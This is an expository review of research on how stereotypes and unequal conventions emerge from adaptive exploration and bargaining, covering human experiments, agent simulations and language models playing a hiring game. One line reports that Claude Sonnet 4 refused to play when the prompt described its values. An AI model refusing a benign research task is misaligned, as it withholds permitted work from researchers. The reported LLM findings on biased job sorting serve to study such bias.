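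This result depends on the agent's starting expectations, which were too low. An agent that started out expecting 0.9 from every group would leave purple after any failure in its first nine picks. 61% of such agents would fail at least once in those picks, and the rest would also leave eventually. Agents get locked in when they have good experiences with one group and expect little from strangers.

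### The hot stove effect

An agent can also misjudge a group that it has tried. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the effect's name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any learning process that repeats what has worked has the same bias against options that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and unfamiliar ones.

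Suppose half of all teal partners row. Many agents each try one teal partner, and only those whose partner rowed try a second. Half the agents stop after one failure and estimate the teal success rate at 0%. A quarter see two successes and estimate 100%, and a quarter see one success and one failure and estimate 50%. The average estimate is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50% and every agent has correctly recorded what it saw. The average is too low because agents that overestimate teal partners after the first try test them again, while agents that underestimate them stop. If every agent had tried a second teal partner, the average would have been 50%.

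Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the agent never completely avoids an option, but picks it less often when it likes it less. He also showed that most Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, underestimate an option's value.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the effect, because the agent gives up on options less quickly. But such an agent also stays longer with options that really are bad.

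Evidence on how strongly the effect influences people is mixed. In Fujikawa's experiment, 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw only the payoff of the one they pressed. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. The students pressed the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, and three of them pressed it just once.

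### Human players in an invented city

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, applied this reasoning to stereotypes. They first simulated agents choosing among four groups for 40 rounds, with a success rate of 0.9 in every group and a starting expectation of 0.5. The agents used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each group with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that the group is the best. These agents explored more than the agent in the worked example, but they still spent most of their rounds with one group and rated it above the rest. Bai and colleagues note that the optimal strategy for a game of fixed length gives results consistent with these, so the false beliefs do not come from a poor choice of method.

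The researchers then had people play the game. Participants ran a small business in the fictional Toma City and chose helpers from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each successful helper earned them one cent. In the condition closest to the simulation, 55 people chose their own helpers, and the program picked helpers at random for another 45. Those who chose took about 22 of their 40 helpers from the group they used most and about five from the group they used least.

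Afterwards, participants estimated how often out of 100 tries each group would succeed. The true rate was 90 for every group. People who had chosen for themselves gave average estimates of 86, 67, 57 and 42, from the best-rated group to the worst. People who had met random helpers also saw differences that weren't there, but much smaller ones, with averages of 93, 88, 83 and 76. When the groups really did differ, with success rates from 0.1 to 0.9, people who chose for themselves mostly found the best group and judged the success rates more accurately.

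A second experiment, with 2,005 people, tested whether participants' beliefs were distorted because they made the choices themselves. Some participants only watched an earlier player's choices and results. Their estimates ranged from 89 down to 54, a slightly wider spread than the 84 to 52 of people who chose for themselves. A lopsided sample is therefore enough to create the stereotype, even without a feeling of control or a wish to defend one's own decisions.

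Real stereotypes are usually more complex than a ranking from good to bad. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) therefore uses a hiring version of the game. The mayor of Toma City asks the player to fill 20 kinds of jobs, from doctor to janitor, with members of the same four groups. Every group again succeeds 90% of the time at every job. The 1,310 participants either chose whom to hire or watched the mayor choose at random.

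Participants who made their own decisions gave different groups different kinds of work. They also generalised from one job to similar ones, so a player who had found a good Reku custodian would then hire Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers. One participant gave most jobs like doctor to Aimas, like lawyer to Tufas, like childcare aide to Wekis and like janitor to Rekus. This participant then rated Aimas as warm and competent, Tufas as competent but cold, Wekis as warm but incompetent, and Rekus as neither warm nor competent. Players varied a great deal, and not all showed such a clear pattern.

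### Language models as hiring consultants

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game. In each of 40 rounds, the model read about one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group, and recommended one of them. It then learned whether the hire had earned a point. The model could see all earlier rounds and use their results. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt type, with the jobs in a new order each time.

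They divided the jobs into four types, by combining high or low competence with high or low warmth. Their main measure, the stratification index, is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread over these types. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's jobs that fall into each type, its entropy is −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ. This is 2 if the jobs are evenly spread and 0 if they are all of one type. The index is then

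stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the four groups,

averaged over all runs. An index of 0 means that every group has the same even mix of jobs, and 2 means that every group does only one type of work. The index measures how groups are sorted between types of work, not how many jobs each group gets.

| Who makes the decisions | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
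| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Frontier models of 2025, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because a group that gets only about ten jobs rarely gets a perfectly even mix of job types. An index of 1.39 would result if each group had 85% of its jobs in one type and 15% in a second.

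### New associations or old ones

Like Guo and Xu, Wu and colleagues compared separate runs to see whether the models had inherited these associations from their training data. The average difference between runs was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, on a scale where 0 means a group got the same mix of jobs in both runs and 1 means no overlap. Most models therefore formed different associations in each run, which suggests they learned them from the early results.

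Wu and colleagues also asked the models for single hiring decisions with no earlier rounds to learn from, and pooled 400 of these for each of ten combinations of model and prompt. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. If 400 hires were random and shared about equally among the groups, it would be only about 0.02. The researchers instead compared the scores with 0.25, the index for random assignment in games of 40 hires, where chance produces more unevenness. Because every score was below 0.25, they concluded that the models had no prior associations. Claude Sonnet 4, when answering directly, had the highest score in this check, and its associations also varied least between runs (0.30). Part of its sorting may therefore reflect associations it already had. The evidence for newly formed associations is stronger for most of the other combinations.

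When the applicants belonged to real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and the jobs were ones that people stereotypically link with these groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted them strongly, with stratification indices from 1.21 to 1.52. But the difference between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models were now mostly repeating associations they already had. A high stratification index alone therefore cannot show whether a bias is new or inherited.

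### More capable models sort more

In all six model families that Wu and colleagues compared, newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's when both answered directly.

Newer models, however, generally do better on BBQ, a standard benchmark for social bias. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) describes BBQ as a question-answering test of whether models follow stereotypes across nine social dimensions, such as gender, race and religion. The possible answers fit a stereotype, contradict it or are neutral. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the models that looked fairer on BBQ tended to stratify more in the hiring game.

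These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. BBQ consists of isolated questions about familiar groups, and a model can avoid many errors by choosing the neutral answer when the text doesn't give enough information. The hiring game has unfamiliar groups and no neutral answer, so a model's score depends on how it uses the results of its earlier choices. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from those results, and so return sooner to a group that has done well. If so, an older model's low index doesn't necessarily mean that it is fairer, because a model that ignored the results and picked more or less at random would also score low.

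### What reduced the sorting

Bai and colleagues had already tried three remedies on 807 human players of the hiring game. They paid a bonus for variety, lowered the success rate, or made two of the groups unavailable in most rounds. With each remedy, people spread jobs more evenly and afterwards saw smaller differences between the groups, but language models proved harder to change.

Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, to 1.5. This made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen 2.5-72B stratified somewhat less, but its score of 0.91 was still above the human level. Raising the temperature probably had little effect because it only weakens a model's existing preference, so a model with a strong preference still makes the same choice most of the time.

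Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced stratification in most of them, though often not significantly. Only Qwen's stratification fell to about the human level. The underlying problem remains because reasoning can't supply results for applicants the model never hired.

The lock-in calculation predicts that an agent will keep moving between groups if only one hire in ten succeeds. Most models did stratify less at this rate, especially when they reasoned step by step. But Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when answering directly, compared with 0.31 when reasoning. The calculation cannot explain the score of 1.23, because it assumes that the agent expects 0.5 from untried groups. An agent that expected 0 from them would stay with the first group that succeeded, however often that group failed later.

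Real jobs also differ in difficulty. The researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate how many people could do each job and used its estimates, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the jobs' success rates. GPT-4o's index was then 0.82 for direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning. When every job had a success rate of 10%, its direct answers had been more even than random assignment.

The researchers also tested whether more facts about each candidate would reduce sorting by ethnic group in a second setting, where the model chose which refugees to settle in which Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, so facts that seemed relevant helped more. But the researchers had assigned ages and education levels at random, and the index counts only sorting by ethnic group. It would also have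 fallen if the model had started sorting people by age or education instead.

The researchers told models to try to be fair, described them as valuing equality, or described the city as one that values diversity. These appeals to fairness sometimes helped, but never as much as rewarding variety. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when the prompt described its values.

Here the mayor gives a diversity bonus on top of the usual point for success. If a group has already had n hires in a type of job, its next hire in that type earns an extra 1/(1 + n). With either kind of prompt, every model except Gemini spread jobs more evenly than random assignment does, and more evenly than people who played for the same bonus.

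The bonus was so much more effective because it changed the payoffs. Each type of job comes up ten times. Giving all ten to one group earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9, while spreading them as evenly as possible over the four groups earns about 6.7. Over all four types of job, the totals are 11.7 and 26.7. The expected points from successful hires are 36 either way, so a model that gives each type of job to a single group now loses 15 points. Temperature, reasoning and appeals to fairness left the payoffs unchanged, so a model trying to maximise its points still had no reason to change a hiring pattern that worked.

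The bonus rewards variety whether or not the groups are equal, so hiring evenly across groups is no evidence that the model has learned they are equal. If groups are suited to different jobs, the bonus also penalises good matches. Wu and colleagues confirmed in such a setting that it can lower the success rate, and warn that an employer may not know in advance whether the groups differ in this way.

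### A free habit and a costly mistake

In the main version of the game, all applicants succeed 90% of the time, so the decision maker loses nothing by sorting people by group. Every possible pattern of hiring produces 36 successes on average. After five successes with one group, the agent in the worked example estimates that group's success rate at 0.86. If it considers every success rate equally likely for an untried group, there is only a one-in-seven chance that the untried group is better. Continuing to hire from the first group is therefore optimal for the agent, or close to it. Sorting harms the applicants, because a Weki who would make a good doctor is considered only for work as a janitor.

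Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a version where the groups differed. Each group was best at one type of job, with a success rate of 0.9, and had rates of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 at the others. Always hiring the best group would now average 36 successes in 40 rounds, compared with 33 for random hiring. After the last round, the researchers asked the models which group was most likely to succeed at each type of job. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the worst group 23.3% of the time.

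This is a failure of optimisation, but a smaller one than it looks, because it was very hard to tell which group was best. An agent that shared out each type of job equally would see each group try it only two or three times. If it then named the group with the best record, it would be right about a third of the time, rising to about 39% with 80 rounds. When the researchers gave the models 80 rounds and told them so in advance, the models had more opportunity to explore and more to gain from it. But they learned no more about which group was best, and were still right only 26.2% of the time.

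### Related tests from 2026

Two studies from 2026 examine the same weakness in tasks without social groups. Neither repeats the hiring game, so the trend towards more stratification has been shown only for models up to 2025.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search for gold on two planets. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each condition. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, people divided their visits about equally. At the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of games, and they rarely switched after finding nothing. Increasing the randomness mostly did not correct this pattern, which is similar to what Wu and colleagues found. When one planet yielded gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models did well, but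 they also tended to visit the better planet first, so their success is weak evidence that they had explored.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports better results for some models. Models chose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and their lost reward was scored from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the labels were meaningless strings of characters and the rewards had no random variation, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about 0.15, the same as a standard exploration algorithm. OLMo-3.1-32B lost 0.29 to 0.47. This problem is much easier than the hiring game because, without random variation, trying each option once reveals which is best.

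When the researchers called the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen's loss rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00, while Gemini's stayed at 0.27 or below. Qwen and OLMo kept choosing an option because of its name and tried the others too little to discover that the name was misleading. The name of a real social group could have the same effect if a model already associates that group with success or failure.

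## Unequal conventions between groups

A group label can determine who gets more when two agents have to divide something, even if everyone knows that the groups are alike, just as it can determine who steers a boat.

### Dividing 100 points

The usual model of such cases is the Nash demand game. Two players each demand a share of 100 points without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the only possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, a player earns the following.

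| Own demand | Partner asks for 40 | Partner asks for 50 | Partner asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

There are two kinds of equilibrium in which the players' demands add up to exactly 100. Both players ask for 50, or one asks for 60 and the other for 40. In either case, a player who asked for more would get nothing.

Suppose that many players without labels meet in random pairs. They can all ask for 50, but they cannot all divide the points 60 to 40, because two players who look alike cannot tell which of them should ask for 60. The closest they can come is a mixture in which two-thirds always ask for 40 and one-third always ask for 60. Asking for 60 then earns 60 × 2/3 = 40 on average, the same as asking for 40, while asking for 50 earns only 33. This mixture is stable, but everyone averages 40 instead of 50, because two players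 who ask for 60 get nothing and two who ask for 40 leave 20 points unclaimed. In simulations, learning populations usually settle on the even split, and O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, attributes this to its greater efficiency.

Labels make the 60–40 division possible. If purple players ask for 60 when they meet teal players, and teal players ask for 40, every match between the groups uses all 100 points. A teal player who asked for 50 instead would get nothing, and a purple player who did so would get 10 points less, so each group's demand is the best reply to the other's. The division is unfair, but it is as efficient as the even split, and teal players earn no less than they would in the wasteful mixture.

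### A class system that starts by chance

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated how a population might arrive at such a division. Their agents could demand 30, 50 or 70. Each agent remembered what its last 10 or 20 opponents had demanded, assumed the next one would behave like them, and made the demand with the highest expected payoff. In the runs described here, it instead picked a demand at random a fifth of the time.

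With 100 unlabelled agents, one run came close to universal even splits after 80 periods, when each agent had played about 80 times. Another run, from a different start, reached a "fractious" state, where agents asked for 30 or 70 and had not learned to compromise. They earned about half what they would have earned by splitting evenly, yet this state lasted for more than a billion periods.

The researchers then divided the agents into two groups of 50, and each agent kept separate memories of the two groups. The agents were otherwise identical and started with random memories. In one run, nearly everyone came to split evenly. In another, members of each group split evenly with each other, but whenever members of different groups met, one group's member took 70 and the other's took 30. In a third, members of the dominant group split evenly with each other, while members of the disadvantaged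 group also fought among themselves.

Axtell and colleagues report that in the very long run, society will spend most of its time near the even split if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random choices are rare enough. But the time needed to get there grows exponentially with the length of memory and the number of agents. Ten unlabelled agents with a memory of 13 took more than 100,000 periods on average to leave the fractious state. Escapes from the class system were so rare that the researchers did not try to measure how long they took.

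In the 40–50–60 game, a longer memory makes an unequal convention harder to overturn by chance. A purple agent does best to keep asking for 60 as long as more than five-sixths of the teal partners it remembers asked for 40 and the rest asked for 50. If it remembers ten partners, two who asked for 50 are enough to change its demand. If it remembers twenty, four are needed. If teal agents ask for 50 by mistake one time in 30, chance alone will change the demand of an agent with the shorter memory about 4% of the time, and of one with the longer memory about 0.4% of the time. The convention is overturned only if many agents change their demands at around the same time.

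### Whether inequality emerges or only persists

Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, repeated the exercise with a different learning rule. His agents tracked how much each demand had earned them, gave less weight to older results, and usually chose the demand that had earned the most. The unequal division was again stable, but it arose only if one group leaned towards high demands at the start, and never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concludes that the model explains how discrimination grows and persists but not how it begins, and he suggests wars and invasions as possible origins. He also never found the fractious state, which he suspects was a product of the original model's constant rate of random choices.

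So whether classes can emerge without an initial bias depends on how agents learn, and probably also on group size. Weisbuch used groups of 100, in which chance differences between agents mostly cancel out. In a group of ten, a few high demands that happen to succeed can create the initial bias his model needs. The weaker claim, that a label can sustain an inequality once it has started, holds under both learning rules.

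### Why minorities tend to lose

In these simulations the groups were of equal size, so neither was more likely to get the larger share. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, made one group smaller. His agents played the 40–50–60 game with both groups and learned by imitation, so a demand became more common within a group if it earned more than that group's average. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in an even split, and each group took the larger share in about 20%. When the minority was 1% of the population, the majority took the larger share in about 62% of simulations and the minority in less than 7%.

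Bruner's explanation is that the minority learns faster. If one agent in ten is teal and pairs form at random, a teal agent has a purple partner nine times out of ten, while a purple agent has a teal partner only one time in ten. How an agent treats partners from the other group therefore affects a teal agent's earnings far more than a purple agent's.

Learning fast is a disadvantage here because the lowest demand earns the most at first. If each demand starts out equally common, asking for 40 earns an average of 40, asking for 50 earns 33 and asking for 60 earns 20. The teal agents, who learn faster, soon learn to ask purple agents for 40. By the time the purple agents adjust, most of their teal partners are asking for 40, and the best reply to that is to ask for 60.

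Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can get the better deal. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still adapt.

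O'Connor found the same effect in agents that, like those of Axtell and colleagues, learn from their own encounters instead of by imitation. The agents started with no memories and chose their first demands at random. In a population of 20 with demands of 45, 50 and 55, a large enough majority was almost certain to end up taking the larger share. Unequal conventions can therefore begin without any built-in bias, at least in populations this small.

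Bruner, however, found no effect when the same fraction of each group switched to its best reply at every step. O'Connor's agents also choose best replies, but they learn only when they meet someone, so minority members learn about the other group sooner. The effect thus comes from unequal speeds of learning, and being in a minority is only one way of learning faster. O'Connor describes a model by Young in which the group with shorter memories does worse, and one by Gallo in which the group with fewer network connections does. In both, the disadvantaged agents see less evidence and so change their demands more readily after a few unusual encounters. Gallo also found that less connected groups did worse in a laboratory experiment.

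The effect persists even when agents meet their own group more often. If teal agents are 20% of the population, 80% of their partners are purple, and 20% of purple agents' partners are teal. If everyone meets the other group a fifth less often, these figures fall to 64% and 16%, but teal agents still meet the other group four times as often as purple agents do. In Bruner's simulations, the majority was just as likely to win the larger share with such separation as without it, though minority members suffered less because they met the majority less often.

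Unequal power has a similar effect. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor 2022) models groups in which some agents have a better fallback if bargaining fails. Suppose an agent gets 30 instead of nothing when the two demands are too high to both be met. Against partners who make each demand equally often, asking for 40, 50 or 60 now earns 40, 43 or 40 on average, so the agent has no reason to lower its demand to 40. LaCroix and O'Connor found that even one powerful member makes the whole group more likely to end up with the larger share. Once a convention has formed, a powerful member of the disadvantaged group gets the same smaller share as the rest of the group.

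### When the minority gains

Fast learning becomes an advantage if the low demand earns little enough. If the possible demands are 20, 50 and 80, and partners make each equally often, asking for 20 earns 20 and asking for 80 earns an average of 27. The minority then learns more quickly to ask for more, and the majority slowly learns to ask for less. With demands of 30, 50 and 70, asking for 30 still earns more than asking for 70, which averages 23. This fits O'Connor's simulations, in which the majority had the advantage when the low demand was 30 or more, and the minority when it was 20 or less. The minority's advantage was smaller, because most of those runs ended in an even split.

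Bruner found another reversal in a game about where to meet. One group prefers a coffeehouse and the other a teahouse, but everyone would rather meet at either place than not meet. When the coffee drinkers were 5% of the population, the groups settled on the coffeehouse in more than 64% of simulations.

O'Connor argues that real conditions usually favour the majority. Risk-averse agents prefer the low demand because they always receive it. When she made her agents risk-averse, the minority's advantage at demands of 20, 50 and 80 became a disadvantage. Initial suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. With a 90% majority and demands of 30, 50 and 70, O'Connor raised the chance that agents would ask for 70 at their first meeting with the other group. The majority then won the larger share in about 85% of runs, up from 20%. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural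 agent-based modeling*, likewise found that majorities gain in coercive bargaining when the level of conflict is high.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on people. In 14 sessions, 112 participants in groups of unequal size bargained repeatedly for real money, with no mention of discrimination. Minority members earned less on average, and the gap emerged as participants learned to bargain. The result is statistically significant, but conventions form in whole populations, so the experiment provides closer to 14 observations than 112. Bruner claims only that group size alone can put a minority at a disadvantage, not that it accounts for most real cases.

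### A stereotype that creates its own evidence

Conventions can also affect what people believe about the groups. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí and colleagues built a game in which reinforcement-learning agents gather wood and stone and sell them to a buyer, which is also a learning agent. Most agents succeed 75% of the time when gathering one of the two materials and 25% of the time when gathering the other, while others specialise in building houses. The buyer sees only a seller's 16-digit code and has to guess what the seller is offering. The sale goes through only if the guess is right.

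When the codes had nothing to do with skill, the buyer learned to recognise individuals. In a population of 300, its guesses matched the sellers' skills 95% of the time. The researchers then made three of each code's digits a group label. In a group of woodcutters, for example, half the members were good at cutting wood, a quarter at mining stone and a quarter at building. The buyer learned the label faster than it learned the individuals, and began to expect wood from the group's miners too, and they increasingly brought it. This happened much more in large populations, where learning about each individual takes longer.

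If one considers only sales, it makes sense for a miner to choose wood when the buyer expects wood 90% of the time. A sale requires two units of the same material and earns one point. Collecting two stones takes the miner 2.7 turns on average, while collecting two pieces of wood takes 8. Selling the stone then takes another 10 turns on average, and selling the wood takes 1.1. The miner therefore earns a point every 12.7 turns with stone and every 9.1 with wood. If the buyer always expected stone, the miner would earn a point every 3.7 turns by selling it.

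The buyer changes only what the miners do with the skills they have, whereas the low expectations of Arrow's employers stop workers from acquiring skills. But each time a miner sells wood, the buyer gets more evidence that members of the miner's group bring wood.

The researchers next replaced the sellers, a fifth at a time, with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their labels, and the stereotyped behaviour became stronger. Finally, they replaced the buyer with an untrained one, which learned the same stereotype from the sellers' behaviour. By then none of the original agents remained and the groups no longer differed in skill. The sellers' total reward was clearly lower than before the replacements began, so this convention, unlike the 60–40 split, was inefficient as well as unfair.

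Conforming may not have been a miner's best strategy, however. The buyer could see each seller's full code, so a miner that kept offering stone might eventually have taught the buyer to expect it. But the miner would have lost sales until then, and the training method heavily discounted later rewards, with a point earned 20 turns later counting for only 12% of a point earned at once. The miners' behaviour is therefore better described as optimal within limits. A teal player in the Nash demand game cannot teach its partners what to expect from it individually, because they remember only what teal players in general have asked for.

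In a final experiment, 447 people played either a miscast seller or the buyer. Sellers increasingly acted against their skill when the buyer expected them to. Those playing the buyer relied on colour, and after all the original sellers had been replaced, they overestimated how common the typical skill was in each group by 19 percentage points. Their scores on questionnaires about social dominance and about justifying the existing system did not meaningfully predict how much they stereotyped. Each participant played against behaviour recorded from the simulation, so nobody could change the other side's expectations. The experiment therefore shows that people stereotype and conform to expectations in these roles, but not that they would create the whole loop among themselves.

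### How an unequal convention can end

A single teal player who asks for 50 loses points. But if more than a sixth of teal players did so, purple players would earn more by asking for 50 than by asking for 60. Until purple players switched, teal players who asked for 50 would earn nothing from partners who asked for 60, so each would prefer to let others do it. O'Connor concludes that anti-bias training may achieve little unless many people also change what they demand.

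Weakening the labels may also make conventions less unequal. O'Connor describes a model by Popa and colleagues in which agents can change their label. Unequal conventions cannot last in this model because members of the disadvantaged group join the other one. Bruner found that, with a minority of 25%, the Red King effect disappeared if agents mistook a partner's group more than about 5% of the time.

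People may also reject an unequal convention even if they earn less by doing so. Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024), in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, had two groups play a game for 100 periods. Partners earned something only if they chose different actions, one of which paid more. Unequal conventions formed between the groups during the first 50 periods, and the researchers then changed the payoffs. Larger inequalities made the conventions less stable, and members of the disadvantaged group were the first to break them.

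In the model, a person who gets the lower payoff l while the partner gets h values the outcome at l − θ(h − l), where θ measures how much the person minds getting less than the partner. If everyone else follows the convention, breaking it earns nothing, so a person breaks it when this value is below zero. With payoffs of 40 and 60, that requires a θ above 2. With payoffs of 20 and 80, a θ above one-third is enough, so far more people would break the convention. A sudden increase in inequality disrupted the conventions more than a gradual one.

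## Favouring one's own group

In-group favouritism means that the members of every group give more to one another than to equally deserving outsiders, whereas under an unequal convention one group takes more and the other lets it. Attachment to the group could explain favouritism, but it can also spread among agents that have no feelings about anyone. This may happen because agents that help only their own group do better than agents that help everyone, or because an agent that helps outsiders loses standing with its own group.

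### Copies of successful neighbours

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) simulated agents on a 50 by 50 grid. Each agent has one of four visible tags and two fixed rules, one for whether it helps neighbours with its own tag and one for whether it helps neighbours with a different tag. Helping slightly lowers an agent's chance of reproducing and raises the recipient's by more. Offspring inherit the tag and the rules, apart from rare mutations, and settle next to their parent.

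The two rules allow four types of agent. After 2,000 rounds, about 75% of agents were ethnocentric, meaning they helped only neighbours with their own tag. Another 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody, and 2% helped only outsiders.

The ethnocentric type does well because, at the border between two clusters, it receives more help than it gives. Suppose agents start with a 12% chance of reproducing, and each act of help lowers the giver's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the receiver's by 3. A purple ethnocentric agent on the border has two purple neighbours that are also ethnocentric and two teal neighbours that help everyone. All four help it and it helps only the two purple ones, so its chance is 12 + 12 − 2 = 22%. The teal agent opposite helps all four of its neighbours but gets help only from the two teal ones, so its chance is 12 + 6 − 4 = 14%. When a cell on the border becomes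 empty, a purple newcomer is therefore more likely to fill it than a teal one.

These agents neither reason nor learn, so they do not choose favouritism, even though it succeeds. Reproduction can also stand for imitation, in which agents copy the habits of successful agents around them. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated imitation directly. Their agents copied more successful agents' rules for giving and for treating outsiders, and cooperation within groups grew alongside prejudice against outsiders. How much prejudice spread depended on the number of groups and how often agents met and learned from outsiders.

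Hammond and Axelrod argue that favouritism lets groups sustain cooperation where selfishness would otherwise prevail. But when Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from their model, more cooperation evolved. A likely reason is that offspring live beside their parents, so an agent that helps every neighbour is already helping mostly relatives with the same rule. Bausch also found that the results were sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography. The simulation is good evidence that favouritism can displace general helpfulness, but not that cooperation depends on favouritism.

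### Reputations that depend on group

Agents that meet many strangers can't rely on living next to relatives, but they can help those with a good reputation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies what happens when reputations depend on group membership. In its game, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that a recipient gains 5. Everyone then rates the donor good or bad, based on whether it gave, whether the recipient had a good reputation, and whether the two belong to the same group. These three facts combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning reputations. Smit and Santos checked which strategies are stable under each rule when one group makes up 90% of the population.

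Under some rules that assess encounters within and between groups differently, majority members can keep giving only to one another while minority members never give. If the majority makes up 90% of the population, about 81% of encounters (0.9 × 0.9) end in a gift, so the population looks cooperative even though the minority receives nothing. If refusing an outsider does not damage a donor's reputation, a donor who gives to an outsider loses 1 and gains nothing in return.

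When the majority never gives, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that never gives doesn't stop the majority from cooperating among themselves. The payoffs may explain this difference. An agent's reputation depends only on its latest decision as a donor, and it has on average one chance to receive help before its next decision. A minority member who gives up 1 to help another therefore protects its reputation for about one chance to receive. If the majority never gives, that chance is worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, because only one donor in ten belongs to the minority. For a majority member whose own group cooperates, it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

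Rules that ignored group membership led to equal treatment, though sometimes because no agent gave anything. Several rules that used group membership still supported widespread and fair cooperation. When Smit and Santos replaced the fixed strategies with 50 reinforcement learners, fewer rules worked. The most dependable was "stern judging", which approves of helping agents with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones, and disapproves of the opposite. Even with this rule, when the benefit of a gift was small relative to its cost, cooperation depended on how many agents cooperated at the start.

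### Turning down good partners to keep others

In the donation game, a donor that refuses an outsider at least saves the cost of the gift. In the partnership model described earlier, both sides lose a profit when an agent refuses an outsider, and agents refuse because their own group would otherwise shun them. *Spontaneous discrimination* (Pęski and Szentes, 2013) gives each agent in this model two colours, so that others can tell whom to shun. The physical colour never changes, while the social colour signals the physical colours of the agent's past partners. Agents see both colours before they decide, and neither colour affects what a partnership earns.

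A 2011 draft by Pęski and Szentes introduces the idea with a town in the southern United States where some white residents belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Klan members punish anyone who associates with non-white people, so an unprejudiced white employer may refuse a non-white applicant out of fear. The threat works only if others can see whom the employer hires. The model removes the Klan, so nobody has a taste for discrimination and agents fear only how others like themselves will react.

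A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can persist. Half the agents are purple and half are teal. Each round, every agent meets one other at random, and a partnership earns each of them 1. An agent's social colour normally matches its physical colour. It switches for five rounds if the agent accepts a partner of the other physical colour, or accepts a member of its own group whose social colour has switched. Everyone follows the rule of accepting only agents whose physical and social colours both match their own.

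1. A purple agent that follows the rule finds a partner in half of its meetings, so it earns 0.5 per round.
2. If it accepts a teal partner, it earns 1 immediately. Its social colour then turns teal, everyone refuses it for five rounds, and it loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. It does better to refuse.
3. A purple agent that meets such an offender could also earn 1 by accepting. But its own social colour would then turn teal and it would lose 2.5, so it refuses as well.
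4. Since other agents have good reason to carry out the punishment, the threat is believable. Everyone obeys the rule, and nobody ever has to punish anyone.

If all the agents ignored colour, each would get 1 per round, twice as much. No single agent can bring this about, because the first to accept an outsider bears the whole penalty. The rule fails if the record of past partners fades quickly. If social colour recovered after one round, an agent that accepted an outsider would lose 0.5 and gain 1.

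The rule hurts a small group much more than a large one. If only one agent in ten is teal, teal agents earn 0.1 per round and purple agents earn 0.9. A teal agent would lose only 0.5 by accepting a purple partner, so it is willing, but the purple agent would lose 4.5 and refuses.

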